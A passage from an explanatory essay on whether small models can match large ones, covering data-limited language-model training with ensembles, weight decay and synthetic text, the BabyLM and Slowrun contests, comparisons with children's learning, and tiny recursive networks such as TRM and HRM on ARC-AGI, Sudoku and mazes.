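Kim and colleagues then trained ensembles, which are groups of models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Combining the models' predictions cancels some of their errors. One proposed explanation is that each model learns a different subset of the useful features in the text.

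| Method | Parameters when used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, best result | at most 1.4 billion | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay | 300 million | 3.57 |
| Strong weight decay, extrapolated | unlimited | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of eight models | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |
| One model distilled from that ensemble | 300 million | 3.36 |
| Ensemble, extrapolated | unlimited | 3.17 |

The loss in the last row is for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models, and standard training would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to reach it. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and standard training would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. That ensemble had 35 parameters per distinct token, 700 times as many as under the Chinchilla ratio.

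When text is scarce, extra parameters can replace some of it. This complicates any claim that a small model is more efficient, because it may need more text to reach the same loss. But the substitution is limited, since even the extrapolated ensemble is equivalent to only about a billion tokens of standard training.

Most of the extra parameters are also unnecessary once training is over. The distilled model in the table kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters. In another test, a model with 300 million parameters generated text, and a new model of the same size was trained on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new model roughly matched the 3.43 predicted for an infinitely large model. This gain came from additional computation, since no stage used a larger network.

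Kim and colleagues did not test compressed encodings. A short code restricts a network much as strong weight decay does, so it could also protect against overfitting. But it might just as easily remove the capacity that made their large models better.

Their methods also helped when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But about half of the ensemble's gain over the ordinary 4-billion-token model came from smaller batches and repeated passes, and the 73-billion-token model was trained with the original settings. The starting model, Llama 3.2, had already been trained on trillions of tokens.

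### Contests with a fixed amount of text

NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest that Q Labs (2026) started in February 2026, limits training data to 100 million tokens of web text. The model with the lowest loss on new text wins, and separate tracks have different limits on computing time.

| Entry | Date (2026) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 2.7 billion parameters | February | 3.402 |
| Best in one hour | April | 3.195 |
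| Best in two hours | May | 3.144 |
| Best with no time limit | April | 3.001 |
| q0 | June | 2.987 |

The starting model already used heavy weight decay. The one-hour record came from many small changes, including better attention layers, averaging the weights from different points in training, and shuffling the documents. Participants also ran six of the layers repeatedly during the last few passes over the data. Unlike in the looped models discussed earlier, looping here added computation without reducing the number of parameters.

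Ensembling won when there was no time limit. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute it needs by taking many models from one training run. They raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles of two passes through the data and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Each new copy also learned from the previous copy's predictions. Finally, they used separate text to set each copy's weight in the ensemble.

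With 256 passes in total, this method reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models. Extending it to 960 passes lowered the loss to 2.987. Mandal and colleagues estimate that Slowrun's reference program, nanochat, would need 12.9 times as much text to reach that loss. The eight separate models had already reduced the text needed by a factor of about ten, so most of the saving comes from ordinary ensembling, regularisation and repetition.

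These factors aren't comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because Kim and colleagues' standard recipe already repeated its text the best number of times, while nanochat's reference run makes one pass. Four passes alone would give a factor of 3.7 by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

Saving text this way takes many parameters. The best 256-pass version of q0 combines 128 copies of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, for a total of 230 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens. A version with only 16 copies performed slightly worse.

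**BabyLM** sets a similar limit, but its organisers want to find out how a system can learn language from about as many words as a child hears. Models may train on 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. In 2024, models trained with more compute tended to score better, so the organisers now allow only about ten passes over the text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that hundreds of repeats would be unlike a child's experience and would favour well-funded teams.

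*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no 2025 entry trained on 100 million words beat the baseline, GPT-BERT. That model, the previous winner, is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. The best new model averaged 39.0, against 43.5 for the best version of GPT-BERT.

When trained on 10 million words, two new models averaged 42.3, against 37.4 for GPT-BERT. One was a mixture of experts, and the other's training focused on hidden words that were hard for it to predict. The average includes tests of how closely a model resembles people, such as whether it learns words in the same order as children, and the mixture of experts led because of its scores on these tests. On the language tasks alone, the best new model scored 58.3 and GPT-BERT scored 57.3.

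Some 2026 entries are more directly relevant to parameter count. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a looped model with 12 million parameters that averaged 35.4 in the 10-million-word track, close to the 37.4 of a GPT-2 baseline with 124 million. But GPT-2 is a deliberately simple baseline, and an ordinary GPT-BERT with 31 million parameters did better than the looped model on all four tasks for which both have results. In the 100-million-word track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a model that beat GPT-2 on eight of nine tests. The model had the highest score of any entry at the time on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge.

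### Choosing the text

Loss falls slowly with more data partly because most new examples resemble ones the model has already learned from. Ben Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2022 that removing such redundant examples could make error fall faster than the usual power law. In their mathematical model, a simple network learns to imitate another one. If training keeps only the hardest examples and discards a larger share as the dataset grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. But when data is scarce, keeping the easy examples works better, because the network has not yet learned the basic pattern.

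Image networks trained on CIFAR-10 also improved faster than a power law. The gain on ImageNet was modest. Sorscher and colleagues could discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, and they ranked the images using a network already trained on ImageNet. Their method therefore reduces how much data a new network has to process, but someone still has to collect the full dataset and train a first network on it.

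Data selection has helped language models, as Patel and Han's comparison of old and new text collections showed. *AutoData* (2026) reports that in a contest to train a small chatbot quickly, switching from FineWeb-Edu to another filtered collection reduced the time to a target score by about 27%. But FineWeb-Edu depends on a large model. Its creators had Llama 3 rate the educational value of several hundred thousand web pages, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. A count of the new model's training text leaves out the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

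Strict selection also leaves less text, so training must repeat it more often. Suppose the developer of a model with 100 million parameters has 2 billion tokens and keeps only the best tenth. Training for the same number of steps now takes ten passes, which adds 0.10 bits per byte by Chai and Xiong's formula. The selected text must be good enough to offset that. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly with noisy collections. Adding computer code to limited English text, by contrast, was worth up to twice as many tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

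### Having a model write the text

Microsoft's phi-1, a 2023 model for writing code, was the strongest early evidence for the value of synthetic data. It has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 7 billion distinct tokens. Most were web code selected by a classifier trained on GPT-4's ratings, and about a billion were textbook-like lessons and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and outperformed much larger models.

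Phi-1 shows that a small model can learn a narrow skill from relatively little text if the text is clear and well chosen. It doesn't show that 7 billion tokens alone are enough, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained on far more text, helped produce the training data, and it carried over part of what they had learned. Later phi models covered more subjects, and Microsoft's report on phi-4 lists factual knowledge as a remaining weakness and attributes it to the model's size, which agrees with the storage experiments.

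In 2025, Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models to test the limits of synthetic text. With a lot of training data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary text, and training on textbook-style text alone gave a notably higher loss in many subject areas. Generating the synthetic text with a model larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably make it better for training.

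Models can deteriorate when they train on their own output, a problem known as model collapse. Kim and colleagues avoided it by keeping the original text in the training mixture. Their experiment is the cleanest evidence that synthetic text can reduce the need for original data, because the model that generated it was trained on only the same 200 million tokens.

BabyLM shows that a teacher trained on a lot of text may help little if it can pass on only a limited number of words. In 2025, one track let models learn from the feedback of a larger model, such as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The rules counted the teacher's words towards the limit and prohibited distillation unless the teacher's training text also counted. The winner trained on the teacher's scores for its stories. It averaged 37.6, barely more than the baseline's 37.3 and well below GPT-BERT.

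### The comparison with children

Recordings made in American homes suggest that children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that current language models are trained on trillions of words, at least 10,000 times as many. People often cite this gap as proof that much better learning methods must exist.

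The size of the gap depends on the ability. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which such models did much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation. Large models can state far more facts than any child, and no learning method could acquire unrelated facts from data that doesn't contain them.

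Also, only part of BabyLM's text is what a child would hear. In the first contest, 39% of it was developmentally plausible, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). The 2026 collection has 28 million words of speech to children, and most of the rest comes from children's books, film subtitles, a simplified encyclopedia and adult conversation.

**Other senses.** A child sees and touches the things that words refer to. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 10^15 bytes to the brain, some 50 times the text used to train a large language model. Much of this is redundant, since one moment looks much like the next. Vision isn't essential for learning language, because blind children learn to speak fluently, although they still have touch, movement and conversation.

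Experiments with images have not closed the gap either. Choshen and colleagues report that none of the BabyLM entries trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and a study in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* found that such models did worse on language-only tests. This is weak evidence about children, because few teams took part and captioned photographs are very different from watching and handling objects while someone talks about them.

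Zador argues that children don't start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped the brain and how it learns. This is plausible, but the genomic bottleneck limits how much evolution can have supplied. At about one bit per character, a trillion words of English contain roughly 5 × 10^12 bits, about 800 times what the human genome can hold in its 3 billion letters of two bits each. Genes therefore can't contain a summary of all the text that a child never reads, but they can contain useful biases, such as a tendency to attend to voices, and rules for learning quickly from few examples.

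Language models have biases too. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that the behaviour of a model trained on a child-sized amount of text depends mostly on its design, training method and starting weights. A model that succeeds at BabyLM therefore doesn't show that children learn the same way. If Zador is right, researchers should be able to reduce the need for data by finding better biases, but the small gains over GPT-BERT suggest this is difficult.

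The brain is also a poor example of a network with few parameters. It has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, or about a million for every word a 12-year-old has heard. Most synapses serve purposes other than language, and a synapse is not equivalent to a parameter, but experience still adjusts an enormous number of synapses individually. In this respect, a child resembles Kim and colleagues' large models more than a network whose weights stay tied to a short code.

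## Can models with a few million parameters match large ones on puzzles?

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network whose standard version has 7 million parameters. Trained on about 1,000 puzzles, TRM outscored several large language models in 2025, and it has become one of the most cited arguments for small models.

The best-known test is ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle has two or three example pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle shown in *Intelligence Analysis of Language Models* (2024), the inputs contain coloured shapes with stray cells scattered around them, and the outputs show the same shapes without the stray cells. An answer counts only if every cell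 is correct, and the solver usually gets two attempts.

The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so a solver can't reuse old answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the average online worker solves 77% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has the same format but harder rules.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also used difficult Sudokus and 30 by 30 mazes where the model must mark the shortest path. Both have exact rules and one accepted answer per puzzle.

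### A tiny network that runs hundreds of times

TRM simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, had published four months earlier. HRM has 27 million parameters in two four-layer networks. Each network updates its own internal state, one more often than the other. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents this design as an imitation of the brain, where processes run at different speeds.

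TRM has no hierarchy and uses a single two-layer network. It works with three sets of numbers: the question x, the current answer y and a hidden state z, which serves as working memory.

1. Set y and z to fixed starting values.
2. Run the network on x, y and z to update z. Do this six times.
3. Run the same network on y and z to update y. The absence of x tells the network that it should now revise the answer.
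4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more, for a total of 21 runs.
5. Convert y into a grid, compare it with the correct grid and adjust the weights.
6. Keep y and z, and start another round from step 2, up to 16 rounds in total.

Correcting the network after every round, called deep supervision, teaches it to improve whatever answer it currently has. To save memory, the training program traces the error back through only the last seven of the 21 runs. The network also learns to estimate whether its answer is correct, which lets training move on to the next puzzle early.

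TRM uses a lot of computation for its size. On a new puzzle, it completes all 16 rounds and so runs its 7-million-parameter network 336 times. This takes about 2.3 billion multiplications per cell, roughly what an ordinary model with 2.3 billion parameters needs per token.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small network | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
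| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | – | – | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Even in 2025, at least one large model, Grok 4, scored well above TRM on both versions of ARC-AGI. The Sudoku and maze results compare specialized models with a general-purpose one. TRM trained on 1,000 puzzles of exactly the kind in the test, while DeepSeek R1 had no such training and had to write out its answer one token at a time.

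### Are fewer layers better?

Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of the Sudoku model at a time:

| Version | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRM without attention | 5 million | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for y and z | 10 million | 82.4% |
| Four layers, half as many updates of z | 10 million | 79.5% |
| 6 runs per round instead of 21 | 5 million | 73.7% |
| Error traced through only the last step | 5 million | 56.5% |

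The four-layer version uses a similar amount of computation to the smaller one, with each round passing through 48 layers instead of 42. It has twice as many parameters but makes more mistakes. In Schwethelm and colleagues' language experiments, by contrast, models with more distinct layers always performed better at equal computation.

Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit because there are so few puzzles, but has no theory to support this. Kim and colleagues' larger language models also did worse when trained on limited text, until the researchers increased weight decay separately for each model size. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports only one weight decay setting for Sudoku, so a four-layer network might do better with a different setting.

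Later results suggest that "less is more" is not a general rule, even for recursive networks. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) lists results for two sizes of another recursive design, the Attractor Model. The version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of Sudokus and 93.1% of mazes, while the one with 7 million solved 54.3% and 46.7%. For ARC-AGI, the looped Transformer in *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) has four layers to TRM's two and trained for twice as many passes. With a single attempt per puzzle, it reached 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

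More data also helps. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) retrained a related model, SFPRM, on the usual 1,000 Sudokus and got 73.6% at best. SFPRM's developers had reported 96.6% with 5,000 Sudokus.

### One network for each puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used even less data. Their system, CompressARC, starts with an untrained network for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's known grids. The description includes the information the network needs about the puzzle and corrections for any cells the network gets wrong. A rule such as "remove the stray cells" makes the description shorter, because the network can then produce the outputs from the inputs. The network also fills in the missing grid, and its answer will be correct if it has found the right rule.

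The network has 76,000 parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, gives its score as 20% on ARC-AGI-1, with about 20 minutes of training per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. It scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC is strong evidence that a network can infer some rules from two or three examples without pretraining. Its small parameter count probably isn't why it can do this, because the network is still large enough to memorise a puzzle easily. At 16 bits each, its 76,000 parameters take up 1.2 million bits, while a puzzle with seven 10 by 10 grids in ten colours contains only about 2,300 bits. The search for a short description discourages memorising, and so does the network's design, which Liao and Gu call "heavily engineered".

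### Where the ARC-AGI scores come from

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and then varied its parts in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32% of the puzzles, which was below the 41% claimed for public puzzles but still impressive for its size. An ordinary Transformer with as many parameters came within about five points of HRM under the same training procedure, so the hierarchy contributed little.

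Repeated rounds mattered much more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. Models trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher than models trained with one, even when both used only one round to answer.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a released TRM model, which scored 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.50% after the last. By contrast, further rounds help on Sudoku, where Glass and colleagues' version of TRM solved 85.1% of puzzles with 8 rounds, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64, although it was trained with at most 16.

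HRM and TRM train on up to 1,000 altered copies of each ARC-AGI puzzle, made by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids and swapping colours. To answer a puzzle, the model answers every copy, reverses the alterations and chooses the most common result. Roye-Azar and colleagues measured an accuracy of 40.00% with this vote and 29.25% without it. The copies also add human knowledge, because someone had to decide which changes leave a puzzle's rule unchanged.

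The training data include the demonstration pairs of the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers to their test inputs. This is legitimate, since a human solver also sees those pairs, but the model learns each rule by changing its weights, not by reading examples when it answers. HRM still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it only on the pairs from the 400 evaluation puzzles, without the other 560 puzzles, so most of its ability came from fitting the puzzles it would have to solve.

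When HRM and TRM solve a puzzle, they receive an input grid and a label for the puzzle, but no demonstration pairs. Each label has its own trained vector of 512 numbers, which must encode the rule to apply. When Roye-Azar and colleagues supplied a wrong label, TRM's accuracy fell from 40% to zero. A new puzzle has no trained vector, so the model can't solve it without more training. Fehr and Torr's small hypernetwork had the same weakness when it relied on labels.

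These vectors are also trained parameters, but the figure of 7 million excludes them. *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (2026) describes a TRM model with a network of 6.8 million parameters and 50,911 vectors, which add about 26 million more. If the full recipe uses a separate vector for each copy of a puzzle, its 1,000 copies of each of 960 puzzles would need about 490 million parameters. The Sudoku and maze models don't have this problem because all their puzzles share one vector.

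Recursion may not be necessary to reach TRM's ARC-AGI scores. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small Transformer, also with a vector for each puzzle, from scratch on the puzzles' demonstration pairs. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, the model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as TRM.

A system without any neural network did better than TRM on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a search for short programs that scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. The search relies on hand-written pattern detectors, the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warns against. Still, a low score on this test evidently doesn't require a large model, or even trained weights.

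### Large models a year later

In mid-2025, small and large models were close on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6% at $1.93 per puzzle in ARC Prize's tests. HRM, a small model, cost $1.68 per puzzle, including training, but scored only 2%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, warns that scores below 5% are generally not meaningful.

Large models have since moved far ahead. LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2* listed GPT-5.5 at 85.0% in June 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the latest ARC Prize contest, whose results came out on 4 December 2026, solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The previous year's winner had solved 24.03%.

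One of the top systems used compression, but its model was still large. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 176-billion-parameter language model that writes and tests programs for each puzzle. To run it on the contest's limited hardware, Frieder removed some of its experts, stored the rest at 3 bits per weight and used distillation. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four L4 chips and a 12-hour limit. If a run covers 240 puzzles, as Case and Danger's description of the contest suggests, the limit allows about 12 minutes per puzzle on one chip.

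Training TRM for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100 chips, which are much faster than L4s. That is 2.4 chip-hours for each of the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Pretraining the large model certainly took far more computation, but nobody has to repeat it for new puzzles. Using the large model can therefore take less computation than training a small one, although Vakde's result shows that a small model can need much less than TRM did.

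Small models have also improved. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It has about ten times as many parameters as TRM and scored more than four times as high. Its score was also higher than that of the best contest entry of 2025, but less than half that of the leading systems.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with short games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000 when it could keep its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, where it kept only its own notes, it scored 62.7% for about $26,000. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% in the standard setup. TRM's method doesn't carry over directly because these games have no demonstration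 pairs to train on.

High scores don't prove that a large model fully understands the rules, either. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Opus produced the correct grid for 87.6% of ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. It passed all five related checks, such as stating the rule and creating a new example of it, on only 37.6%. TRM can't attempt most of these checks because it only produces output grids.

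### Beyond puzzles

Most research that builds on TRM has stayed with puzzles. Glass and colleagues replaced its two states with a single one, in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly. The model reads its answer only from the slow ones. It solved 92.1% of Sudokus, compared with 88.3% for their retrained TRM, which had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. The retrained TRM was also unstable, and its accuracy fell to 77.3% by the end of training. On ARC-AGI-1, the new version scored 50.0%, compared with TRM's published score of 44.6%. The gain on ARC-AGI-2, from 7.8% to 8.3%, is less than one puzzle out of 120.

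Glass and colleagues also found a mistake in TRM's maze training. When the original program rotated a maze, it rotated the marked path too. Many mazes have several shortest paths, so the rotated path was often not the one the test would have accepted. Correcting this raised TRM's score from the published 85.3% to 94.5%, so part of the small model's apparent limit was due to an error in its data.

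Another way to improve TRM is to give it more attempts. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) adds random noise, runs many attempts in parallel and uses the network's own estimate of correctness to choose among them. Glass and colleagues report that this solved 98.75% of Sudokus. The method again uses more computation to improve accuracy without adding parameters.

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the tests to arithmetic and the Game of Life, in which simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes. In the arithmetic task, the model sees the numbers and the result of a calculation and has to recover the missing operators. Like the earlier tests, these new tasks have exact rules. Glass and colleagues cite language research that includes Han's comparison of a looped model with two update speeds and one with a single speed. That comparison tests whether a second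 speed helps, so it doesn't show whether a tiny model can replace a large one.

Sudoku is an especially favourable case for a small network. Its rules fit into a sentence, and a programmer can write a complete solver in under a kilobyte. TRM's Sudoku network has 5 million parameters, which take up about 2.5 MB at 4 bits per weight. *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* measured almost no loss of accuracy at that precision. This is far more space than a solver needs, so it is not surprising that a good method fits in the network. It is impressive that training finds one from 1,000 examples.

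Unlike Sudoku, text also contains many unrelated facts that extra rounds can't supply, so TRM's success on Sudoku is weak evidence about how many parameters a language model needs. A more informative test would be to train recursive networks of several sizes on a task that combines exact rules with many unrelated facts, using the same data for all of them and tuning weight decay separately for each size.
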